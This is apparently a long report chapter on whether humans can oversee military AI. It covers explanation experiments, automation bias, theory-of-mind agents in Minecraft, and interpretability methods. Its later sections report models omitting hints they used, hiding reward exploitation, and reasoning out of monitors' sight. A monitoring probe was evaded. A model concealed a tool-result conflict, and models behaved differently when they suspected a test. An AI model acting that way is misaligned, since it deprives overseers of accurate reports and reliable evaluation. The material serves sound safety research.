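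A team at Oregon State University that took part in XAI began by looking for the best kind of explanation and ended up changing how people used explanations. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes this work. In the first experiment, 124 people watched a program control a tank in a simple strategy game and choose which of four areas to attack. Before each of 14 decisions, they tried to predict the program's choice, then saw what it did.

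Some people saw no explanation. Others saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the scene that the program focused on, or bars showing the program's estimated reward for each action, or both. Only those who saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the program worked than people who saw no explanation. The reward bars helped people predict the program's actions more than the maps did, but success varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and even people who understood the program better could not reliably predict it. People showed no sign of improving over time.

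The team wondered whether the program was part of the problem, since it did not plan ahead in a way that people could follow. They built another one that searched through possible futures in a version of the game StarCraft II, and displayed part of the search as a tree. In a small comparison, 11 people who saw the tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the program's reasoning, while 11 others who saw explanations of a program without such a search made 20. The people who saw the tree still had to work out how to study all the information in it.

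Dodge and colleagues therefore borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. A facilitator first explains the task and the program's objective. For each decision, the people assessing the program then consider what should happen, watch what does happen, explain why, and write down what they have learned. At the end they draw general lessons from all the decisions. Making a prediction first gives them an opinion of their own to compare with the program's choice, so they don't just go along with it.

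The team then tested whether this process helped people find ten known flaws in the program's reasoning. The participants had experience of strategy games but no background in AI, and everyone received the same explanations. People who used the review process reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, which suggests they weren't simply complaining more.

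This is some of the most encouraging evidence in the field, partly because it concerns finding mistakes, where the transparency displays did least well. It also suggests that explanations work better as training material than as something to glance at before a decision. The review takes too long for the lieutenant to use while a truck approaches, but a unit could spend a week reviewing a drone's recorded flights before taking it to the bridge. The unit might discover that the drone flies towards warm objects at dusk, and decide to restrict where it can go.

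### Larger reviews of explanations and human–AI teams

Researchers outside the military have run many more experiments, with tasks such as diagnosing disease or spotting fake reviews. Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled results from some of them in 2022. People did better with explained AI advice than alone, but they did not do detectably better than people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so most of the benefit seemed to come from the advice itself.

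In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did somewhat worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

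The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and today's models are much more capable. If the pattern holds, the better the AI, the harder it is for a human supervisor to improve its accuracy. That would weaken the argument that a person in the loop makes a weapon safer. The person may still be needed for other reasons, such as knowing about tonight's crossing or being answerable for the attack. But an army that relies on the lieutenant to catch the robot's errors should first check that the lieutenant can recognise those errors better than the robot can.

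### Automation bias in national security

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before modern AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. Students with the computer missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be completely reliable. Mosier and her colleagues had found similar errors among professional pilots, so experience alone doesn't prevent them.

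Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

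People's responses to AI advice varied with their knowledge of AI, but not linearly. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected their answers.

For an army, the worrying group is people with a moderate amount of knowledge, because a short course on how the robot's software works might move a lieutenant from too much suspicion to too much trust. That is a guess, since Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different amounts of knowledge and did not train anyone and measure the change. Their participants were also members of the public, who had never been held responsible for misidentifying an aircraft.

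Surveys of serving officers help fill this gap. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who co-wrote the work on brittleness described earlier, surveyed officers studying at American war colleges and found that they could support the adoption of AI-enabled weapons without necessarily trusting them. An officer who distrusts a weapon may still want it because the enemy will have one.

These surveys are valuable because officers like these will help decide how armies use autonomous weapons. But the surveys measure attitudes, and people don't always act on their attitudes. An officer who reports distrust may still approve the robot's two hundredth proposal without looking at the picture. To test this, researchers would need to show officers some wrong proposals and count how many they approve, as the experiments with students did.

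### Students, simple tasks and safe rooms

Most of the volunteers in the vehicle experiments were students of about 20, working for course credit and a small bonus. Soldiers have more relevant training and stronger reasons to care. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies with experts and more realistic equipment, including one on soldiers' manoeuvres and one on nuclear power plants, have generally found that transparency helps. But experts in those settings often supervise a system and intervene when necessary, rather than judge a series of separate proposals. Experiments in which people accept or reject Plan A therefore provide little evidence about whether a lieutenant would notice that a drone had left its post.

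The tasks also made it unusually easy for people to judge the software. Every mission had a right answer, which the students learned immediately afterwards, so they could gradually work out how far to trust the software. A lieutenant who approves an attack may never find out who was in the truck. In the vehicle experiments, the map was always correct, so the clues to each mistake were also on the screen. At the bridge, the robot's camera may supply both the recommendation and the evidence for it, so if the camera has missed a child behind the truck, even a transparent display will show a clear road.

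The software was also wrong in a quarter of the missions in the 2024 study, partly because researchers need enough errors to measure anything. A weapon that was wrong that often would probably never reach a unit. If only one proposal in 200 is wrong, the lieutenant will have much less reason to stay alert, and the results for highly reliable software suggest that the lieutenant would catch a smaller share of the errors than the students did. An experiment on such rare mistakes would need thousands of trials per person or very many people.

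The students were in no danger, and the worst outcome was a smaller bonus. Fear might make a lieutenant check more carefully, or approve anything that seemed likely to remove the threat, and no ethical experiment can put people in real danger to find out which. Armies could partly test this in live exercises. Airports already test their security staff by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. Similarly, a unit could add a few farmers' trucks to the robot's proposed targets during a long, tiring exercise and record how many its officers approved.

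## Experiments on machines that model people

A lieutenant may approve a wrong proposal because they don't know that a farmer's truck uses the road every evening. If the robot could tell that the lieutenant didn't know this, it could send the fact along with the picture. To do this, it would need a machine theory of mind, which is a model of what a person knows, believes and wants. Researchers have tested such models on real people, mostly as they played the video game Minecraft.

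### Reading one player

DARPA ran the largest set of these experiments in its programme Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams. DARPA's *ASIST* describes the aim as building software agents that infer what their human partners want and know, predict what they will need, and help them. Six research groups each built an agent. The experiments started with one person searching a damaged building alone.

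In the study described by Huang et al. (2023), 57 players each completed three ten-minute missions. Players earned 10 points for rescuing a green victim and 30 for a yellow one, which took twice as long to rescue and died after five minutes. Some players learned these values beforehand, some learned both the values and that a device beeped to show which victims were in a room, and the rest learned neither. The agents had to infer which training each player had received and predict whether the player would rescue the victim in view. Three graduate students who knew the game well did the same from video.

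The students identified the training correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. The three agents that attempted the task scored between 64 and 80 per cent. The students scored 67 per cent at predicting rescues, and the agents scored between 70 and 96 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents because they received a precise log of every action, while the students had to answer in real time without replaying the video. The agents' scores were also reported by their own developers.

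The students may have done worse partly because they listened to the players. During pauses, an experimenter asked which victims the player would save next. One player answered "yellow", then saved a green victim. Players later explained that a victim they walked past could be hard to find again. A robot at the bridge could face the same problem if the lieutenant promised to deal with tanks first but then stopped a nearby truck. The robot would be wrong to conclude that the lieutenant had been dishonest or had changed the aim of the mission.

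### Three players with different information

In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied 64 teams of three. Each team played two 15-minute missions, and reviving a critical victim took all three players together. Each player's map had different parts missing. Players could also leave numbered markers outside rooms. Two players in each team received a key in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third received a key with those two meanings reversed, and the researchers did not tell the team.

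The Minecraft task resembles the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of Sally's false belief. In Minecraft, an agent had to predict whether the player with the odd key would enter a room that a teammate had marked.

The six agents also had to infer who held which map and which key, and predict the team's final score. They did better than guessing in nearly all cases, but the human observers beat every agent on all four measures. The agents were furthest behind at inferring false beliefs and the actions that followed from them. This is the ability that would matter most if the lieutenant misunderstood what the robot was doing.

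The agents' guesses about the maps did not reliably improve during a mission, apparently because many players ignored their maps and so gave little sign of what they knew from them. Predictions of the score did improve, but that is less impressive, since a team near the end of a mission has little time left to change its score.

### How one agent inferred a false belief

The University of Arizona's agent, ToMCAT, used Bayesian theory of mind. This method applies Bayes' rule to what a person might believe, much as the earlier strike example applied it to what an operator might want. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) describes how ToMCAT found the player with the odd key.

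ToMCAT started with a one-in-three chance that each player had the odd key. Every second, it recorded which victims were on each player's screen and which markers the player placed. It treated any visible victim as noticed and remembered for about five seconds. A player who saw a victim and then placed marker 1 was therefore probably using the odd key. But the team might have agreed to use that key, so ToMCAT also kept a separate estimate of the team's shared meaning.

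Some invented numbers show why that second estimate matters. Suppose players follow whichever key they are using 90 per cent of the time.

| What the agent has seen and assumed | Chance that player 3 has the odd key |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% |
| Player 3 puts marker 1 by a victim, and the team cannot have agreed on a key | 82% |
| The same marker, but there is an even chance that the team agreed to use the odd key | 47% |
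| Player 1 then puts marker 2 by a victim | 76% |

The agent sometimes has to watch one person to find out what another believes. In the third row, the marker could reflect either player 3's own key or an agreement. More markers from player 3 would hardly help, because both explanations predict them. Player 1's marker helps because it makes an agreement unlikely.

In tests on 52 missions, ToMCAT picked the right player 65 per cent of the time. On 12 further missions it scored 41 per cent, while human observers scored 33 per cent, the same as guessing. Over so few missions, ToMCAT's lead amounts to about one extra correct answer. It did worst when players hardly used markers or gave them a new meaning. One player used marker 2 for rooms blocked by rubble, which ToMCAT would treat as evidence of the odd key. It also did not use the players' voice chat, which might have settled the matter.

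### When the agents gave advice

In the third study, the agents sent text messages to teams during two 17-minute missions, while other teams had a human adviser or none. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the human advisers did not significantly improve performance compared with having no adviser.

Their own agent, from the University of Southern California (USC), also used Bayesian theory of mind, but it modelled only teamwork, such as coordination and motivation, and contained no information about the rescue task. The developers set many of its assumptions by what they call "significant guesswork". Its 13 teams had the lowest mission scores of any group, though they had tended to score lower on tests of gaming skill beforehand. They scored highest for collective effort, above even the teams with a human adviser.

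Some of the agent's messages may have worked. When it pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. When it suggested helping a player who had several requests outstanding, the problem eased in only 2 of 20. The agent stepped in when things were going badly, so some improvement was likely anyway.

In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) reanalysed conversations from 111 teams in this study and sorted them into eight patterns associated with higher or lower scores. Teams without an adviser did best. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the USC agent, conclude that this group had stronger teams to begin with. Their evidence is weak because they judged a team's quality from conversations during the missions, which any advice could already have affected. The tests of gaming skill are better evidence because players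 took them before any agent had sent a message.

The content of the messages may have mattered too. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) found that teams scored higher when a larger share of their messages contained useful information or progress reports, and lower when a larger share offered encouragement. In one mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

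Messages that stated what a player seemed to think or need did no better. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (2023), by the same group, found that teams that received more of these messages scored lower (a correlation of −0.29), though this may be because struggling teams prompted more of them. Still, a machine can infer someone's state of mind correctly and have nothing useful to tell them. For example, one message was "Blue, it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim", but Blue presumably knew this already.

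Adam Fouse, a researcher at Aptima, which worked on the programme with Arizona State University, told ASU News that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had proved "a bit limited". Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, partly blames the game. Players could do well without much social reasoning, so an agent that reasoned about their minds had little to add.

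The game was also easier for the agents than combat would be. They received a clean record of every movement, the researchers had told them that exactly one player held the odd key, and no player was trying to fool them. Poor results in the game are therefore stronger evidence of how agents would perform in combat than good results are. Advice may be more useful in combat, though, since soldiers who can't see or hear each other may need more help than three gamers on a voice call.

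### Matching a particular person's choices

A machine might have all the information the lieutenant has and still choose differently, because it weighs the same facts differently. DARPA's In the Moment programme works on this problem in military triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. Experienced medics can disagree about such cases without any of them being wrong.

Researchers describe a medic by a few attributes, such as how much weight the medic gives to a patient's blame for the situation. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. A language model with no further instructions treated the thief first. When researchers told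 it to give weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, which builds these systems for DARPA, describes a method in which a language model scores how strongly each option reflects an attribute, such as attention to blame. Simple arithmetic, not the model, then picks the option whose score is closest to the medic's own. Suppose the choice is between treating a thief, which scores 0.1, and treating another person, which scores 0.9. For a medic who scores 0.2, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the software chooses the thief. For a medic who scores 0.8, it chooses the other person.

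When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it planned to show professionals decisions from a matched program, an unmatched one and a human, without telling them which was which, and ask whom they would trust to decide. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, now gives results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When participants had to choose between the two programs, they picked the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

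That is a strong preference, but it is for one machine over another. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the programme's target as handing 85 per cent of human decisions to AI, which is a much bigger step. How closely a program's choices matched a participant's own also explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much participants trusted it.

An army may not want a perfect match, either. One of the attributes is how far a medic favours patients from their own unit, and a program that copied this would favour them too. In a weapon, the equivalent attribute might be how many civilian deaths a commander will accept, and a machine that accurately copied a reckless commander would accept just as many. The programme's current phase, which began in April 2025 and adds cybersecurity, aims to delegate decisions with the human off the loop, so nobody would review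 each one.

### Language models and experts in war games

In the Moment measures a few traits of one person. Language models are trained on text about many different people and crises, so an army might instead ask one to predict what its own commander, or the enemy's, would do.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had OpenAI models simulate such teams. The models and the experts agreed broadly but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the teams' discussions, the players hardly argued. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices, so a commander would have learned little from it about what a particular rival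 would do.

Those models are now several generations old. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer ones play leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and intended, but used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. The opponents were other models, so the games don't show how well a model would predict a human leader.

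Research outside the military is more informative about how well machines can model people. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. Other researchers soon found that Centaur still predicted choices surprisingly well when they removed the description of the task, so it may rely partly on patterns in the answers.

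Another 2025 project, SimBench, compared models' predictions with people's answers in 20 datasets. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Larger models did better, so today's models probably score higher. But the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant improved its predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them on questions where people differ, as lieutenants may well do about whether to fire at the truck. Repeating Lamparth's comparison with current models would be a good way to check whether this weakness remains.

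### Recognising surrender

Nearly everyone in these experiments was cooperating with the machine, or at least had no reason to mislead it. People facing an autonomous weapon may badly want to make themselves understood or to deceive it.

Surrender is an intention, and soldiers express it in many ways. Software could learn to recognise raised hands and white flags, but soldiers also drop their rifles, lie down or walk slowly towards the other side. A soldier who is running away hasn't surrendered, and one who is crawling may be wounded, giving up or moving to a better firing position. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone by waving white cloth at it, which worked because people on a battleship were watching the video.

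In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a weapon that can't reliably recognise surrender may still be acceptable if it hits soon after launch, since its targets would have little chance to surrender anyway. The inability to recognise surrender is a much stronger objection to a weapon that searches for hours. By this reasoning, the ground robot that guards the bridge all night needs to recognise surrender far more than a missile does.

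Better recognition also gives enemies a way to deceive the robot. If enemy soldiers learn that it never fires at people with raised hands, they can raise their hands, walk up to it and disable it. Faking surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but some soldiers may do it anyway. An army could make the robot harder to fool by requiring more proof of surrender before it holds fire, but it would then shoot more people who really had surrendered. A human sentry faces the same choice but can shout an instruction and watch how the person reacts.

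### The Marines and the cardboard box

Other people will try to avoid being recognised at all. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre retells a story from Phil Root, then a DARPA official, about a test of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent several days training it on US Marines walking around in front of it. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected.

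All eight Marines evaded the detection system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another dressed up as a fir tree. A person would have spotted any of them, but the system had learned what Marines looked like when walking.

This is one official's account of an informal test on an old system, and current software would probably recognise a somersaulting Marine. The Marines' advantage may remain after these particular tricks stop working, because they could choose their behaviour after the training had finished. An enemy would look for gaps in the training on purpose, while the player who used a marker for rubble would have misled ToMCAT by accident. Engineers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the enemy could then try something else. Engineers could also set the robot to treat any unfamiliar moving object as a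 possible soldier, but at the bridge that might include a farmer pushing a cart piled with hay.

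## Tests of whether stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the ground robot flags the farmer's hay cart as a possible soldier, and the lieutenant's screen shows the reason "upright figure moving on foot". The reason looks convincing because the lieutenant can see the farmer's legs behind the cart. But the software may have flagged the cart because of a warm patch in the hay, and a second program may have written the reason afterwards by describing the picture. The explanation would then describe the scene correctly but not be faithful, because it would leave out what caused the flag.

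The difference matters because a lieutenant who believes the explanation will expect the robot to ignore the next cart if nobody is pushing it, and will be wrong if the hay is warm again.

To find this kind of error, researchers have to change something and watch what follows, because reading an explanation closely won't reveal it. If they edit the farmer out of the picture and the robot still reports a soldier, the farmer wasn't necessary to the result. They can also change the software and check whether its explanation changes too.

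### Heat maps and scrambled networks

Engineers often explain an image classifier with a saliency map, also called a heat map. The simplest method calculates how much the score for "truck" would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Here S is the score, xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel, and the fraction is the rate at which S changes when only that pixel changes. Other methods modify this calculation, often to get a cleaner picture.

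Heat maps have exposed real faults. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used one to find that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, which appeared on many of the horse pictures in its training data. The map only suggested that the tag mattered. They confirmed it by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues had tested the maps in 2018. They replaced a network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This left the network unable to classify images. A map that reflected what the network had learned should have broken down too, and the maps from some methods did, including the simple one above. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still produced much the same crisp outlines after the later layers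 were randomized. They behaved rather like edge detectors, which trace the shapes in a picture regardless of what the network has learned about them.

At the bridge, an edge detector would outline the truck neatly, and the lieutenant would probably take the outline as evidence that the robot had based its decision on the truck.

Scrambling a classifier's weights can rule out a saliency method, but a method that passes this test may still be unfaithful in other ways. Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights the back of a truck, the classifier could be responding to a gun mount, some mud or a shadow.

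### Planting a clue in the question

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers use a hint test to check whether this reasoning gives the real reasons for the answer. Suppose a model reads a description of a truck and answers "civilian". The researchers ask again, but add that a commander believes the truck is hostile. If the model now answers "hostile", the added sentence almost certainly caused the change. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the commander's belief or only the truck's wheels and paint.

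admission rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers the hint changed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so length is a poor sign of candour. When Anthropic trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

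Those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, most of them much newer. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and information the model should not have had. Admission rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its admission rate better than its size did.

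Scores depend partly on what counts as mentioning a hint, so the higher ones aren't reliable evidence of steady progress since 2025. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods of judging this to the same 10,276 changed answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is too little to explain the gap between 40 and 90 per cent, but enough to make smaller differences between studies unreliable.

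The lieutenant would also be more likely to see a short answer than several pages of reasoning. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing simply because short answers leave most things out. In either case, a supervisor who reads only the final answer misses much of the evidence.

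How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. An army that tested a system only with harmful hints could therefore greatly overestimate how often it acknowledges what influenced its answers.

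A hint test covers only the clues that researchers thought to plant. A model could mention all of them and still leave out something it picked up in training, such as a link between muddy trucks and enemy trucks. But incomplete reasoning can still be useful. If an agent's reasoning includes a plan to fire before the lieutenant replies, a supervisor can act on that without knowing everything that caused it.

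The newest measurements suggest that written reasoning will become less useful to supervisors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control the form of their written reasoning. Better basic training improves the first ability, and further training by reward can improve the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

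The reasoning of the strongest models is already becoming harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

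### People's reasons under the same kind of test

Psychologists ran similar tests on people decades earlier. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and 12 per cent the one furthest to the left. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

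This doesn't quite show that the shoppers' reasons were false. Someone who handles four pairs in turn may really feel that the last one is softer, so the position could have caused the impression, and the impression could have caused the choice. But Nisbett and Wilson also found in several experiments that outsiders who only heard about a situation guessed much the same reasons as the people in it had given. They concluded that people often explain themselves with general ideas about what ought to matter, which outsiders share. A language model has learned from a vast number of such explanations, so it could easily give a normal human reason for an answer that had some other cause.

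In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

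A 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions, a less trivial subject than faces. The 160 participants filled in a trick questionnaire that then reversed some of their answers. One statement was that Israel's violence against Hamas was defensible despite the civilian casualties. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first marked.

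Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely explain a decision they never made, though not that most of their ordinary explanations are wrong. Still, if the lieutenant approves an attack on the truck and a week later an investigator asks why, the answer may be a reconstruction, and the lieutenant would have no way of telling whether it was. Machines shouldn't have to give a perfect account of their reasons, since people don't give one.

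The experiments on people and models differ too much to show whether people or models give more faithful reasons. But models are easier to test, because researchers can rerun a model with only the hint removed, which they can't do with a person, and can look at the numbers inside it.

### Reading the numbers inside a network

As a network processes its input, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. If activations contain information that the written reasoning leaves out, a tool that reads them could reveal it.

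The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that detects one concept. Engineers collect activations from examples with and without, say, a civilian in view, and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. The probe can then raise an alarm if the robot proposes to fire while its activations resemble those for "civilian". But the alarm doesn't show whether the concept affected the decision. Henry, who builds such probes, makes the same reservation in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), and notes an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues drove a probe's detection rate to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

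A probe finds only what its makers chose to look for, so researchers have tried to translate activations into ordinary language. *LatentQA* uses examples with known answers to train a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, but nobody knows the right answer in the cases that matter most.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round this at Anthropic. They start with two copies of the language model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions from which the second can make a close reconstruction, so nobody has to supply the correct translation. The score is

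1 − (error of the reconstruction / error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the description was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

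The researchers also tested whether the descriptions of the model's activations captured causes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description suggested that the line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house", as intended. In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions offered a reward for even ones. It gave even numbers and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common.

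In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A second method, which traces how activations affect one another, supported this account. Decision-support software could discount a new sensor report in the same way. It might be right, as the model was here, but its operator would want to know about the conflict.

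### What translation finds and what it gets wrong

Translating a model's activations into words has been most useful for detecting when the model treats a situation as a test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translated activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases in a destructive coding test and on 26 per cent of problems in a standard programming test, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

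This could affect weapons too, because armies approve them based on trials. Henry describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but stated in over 80 per cent that it might be in a test. Researchers then suppressed the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some settings, the model took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios, though most settings gave 5 per cent or less. Random changes to the activations had no such effect. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even so, the original score of zero was a poor predictor of what the model would do when it believed a situation was real.

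The translations can also be false. The one for the rabbit rhyme included a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby points. But they could directly check only statements about the input, because nobody can look up whether a statement about the model's reasoning is true. The researchers try to confirm those statements by another method.

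They also tried a harder test, in which an automated investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator usually failed, but it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translator, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools.

### The state of the field in December 2026

Lindsey's update, published on 3 December, explains why Anthropic's team has changed direction. For years it tried to break networks into understandable parts and work out how the parts produce behaviour. Doing this in full has proved difficult, while translating a network's activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) explains a similar move away from complete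 reverse-engineering that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats and cars, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. After changes to the classifier's design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

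The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. If Cammarata is right, the result may help with weapons sooner than with chatbots, since a drone's camera software is far smaller than a leading language model and much more like the classifier in the essay. But knowing what each neuron responds to is not yet enough to know what the drone will do.

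Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### What could run on a weapon

Whether an army could use one of these methods in combat depends mainly on how fast it runs.

| Method | During combat | Before deployment or after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Possible if the onboard computer has capacity to spare | Scramble the weights to check the method |
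| Written reasoning | A second program could read it and raise alarms | Run hint tests |
| Probe for one concept | Possible, since it needs little calculation | Check it on local terrain and targets |
| Translation into text | At a few chosen moments at most | Examine whole missions, a sample at a time |
| Tracing causes inside the network | Too slow | Specialists can examine selected decisions |

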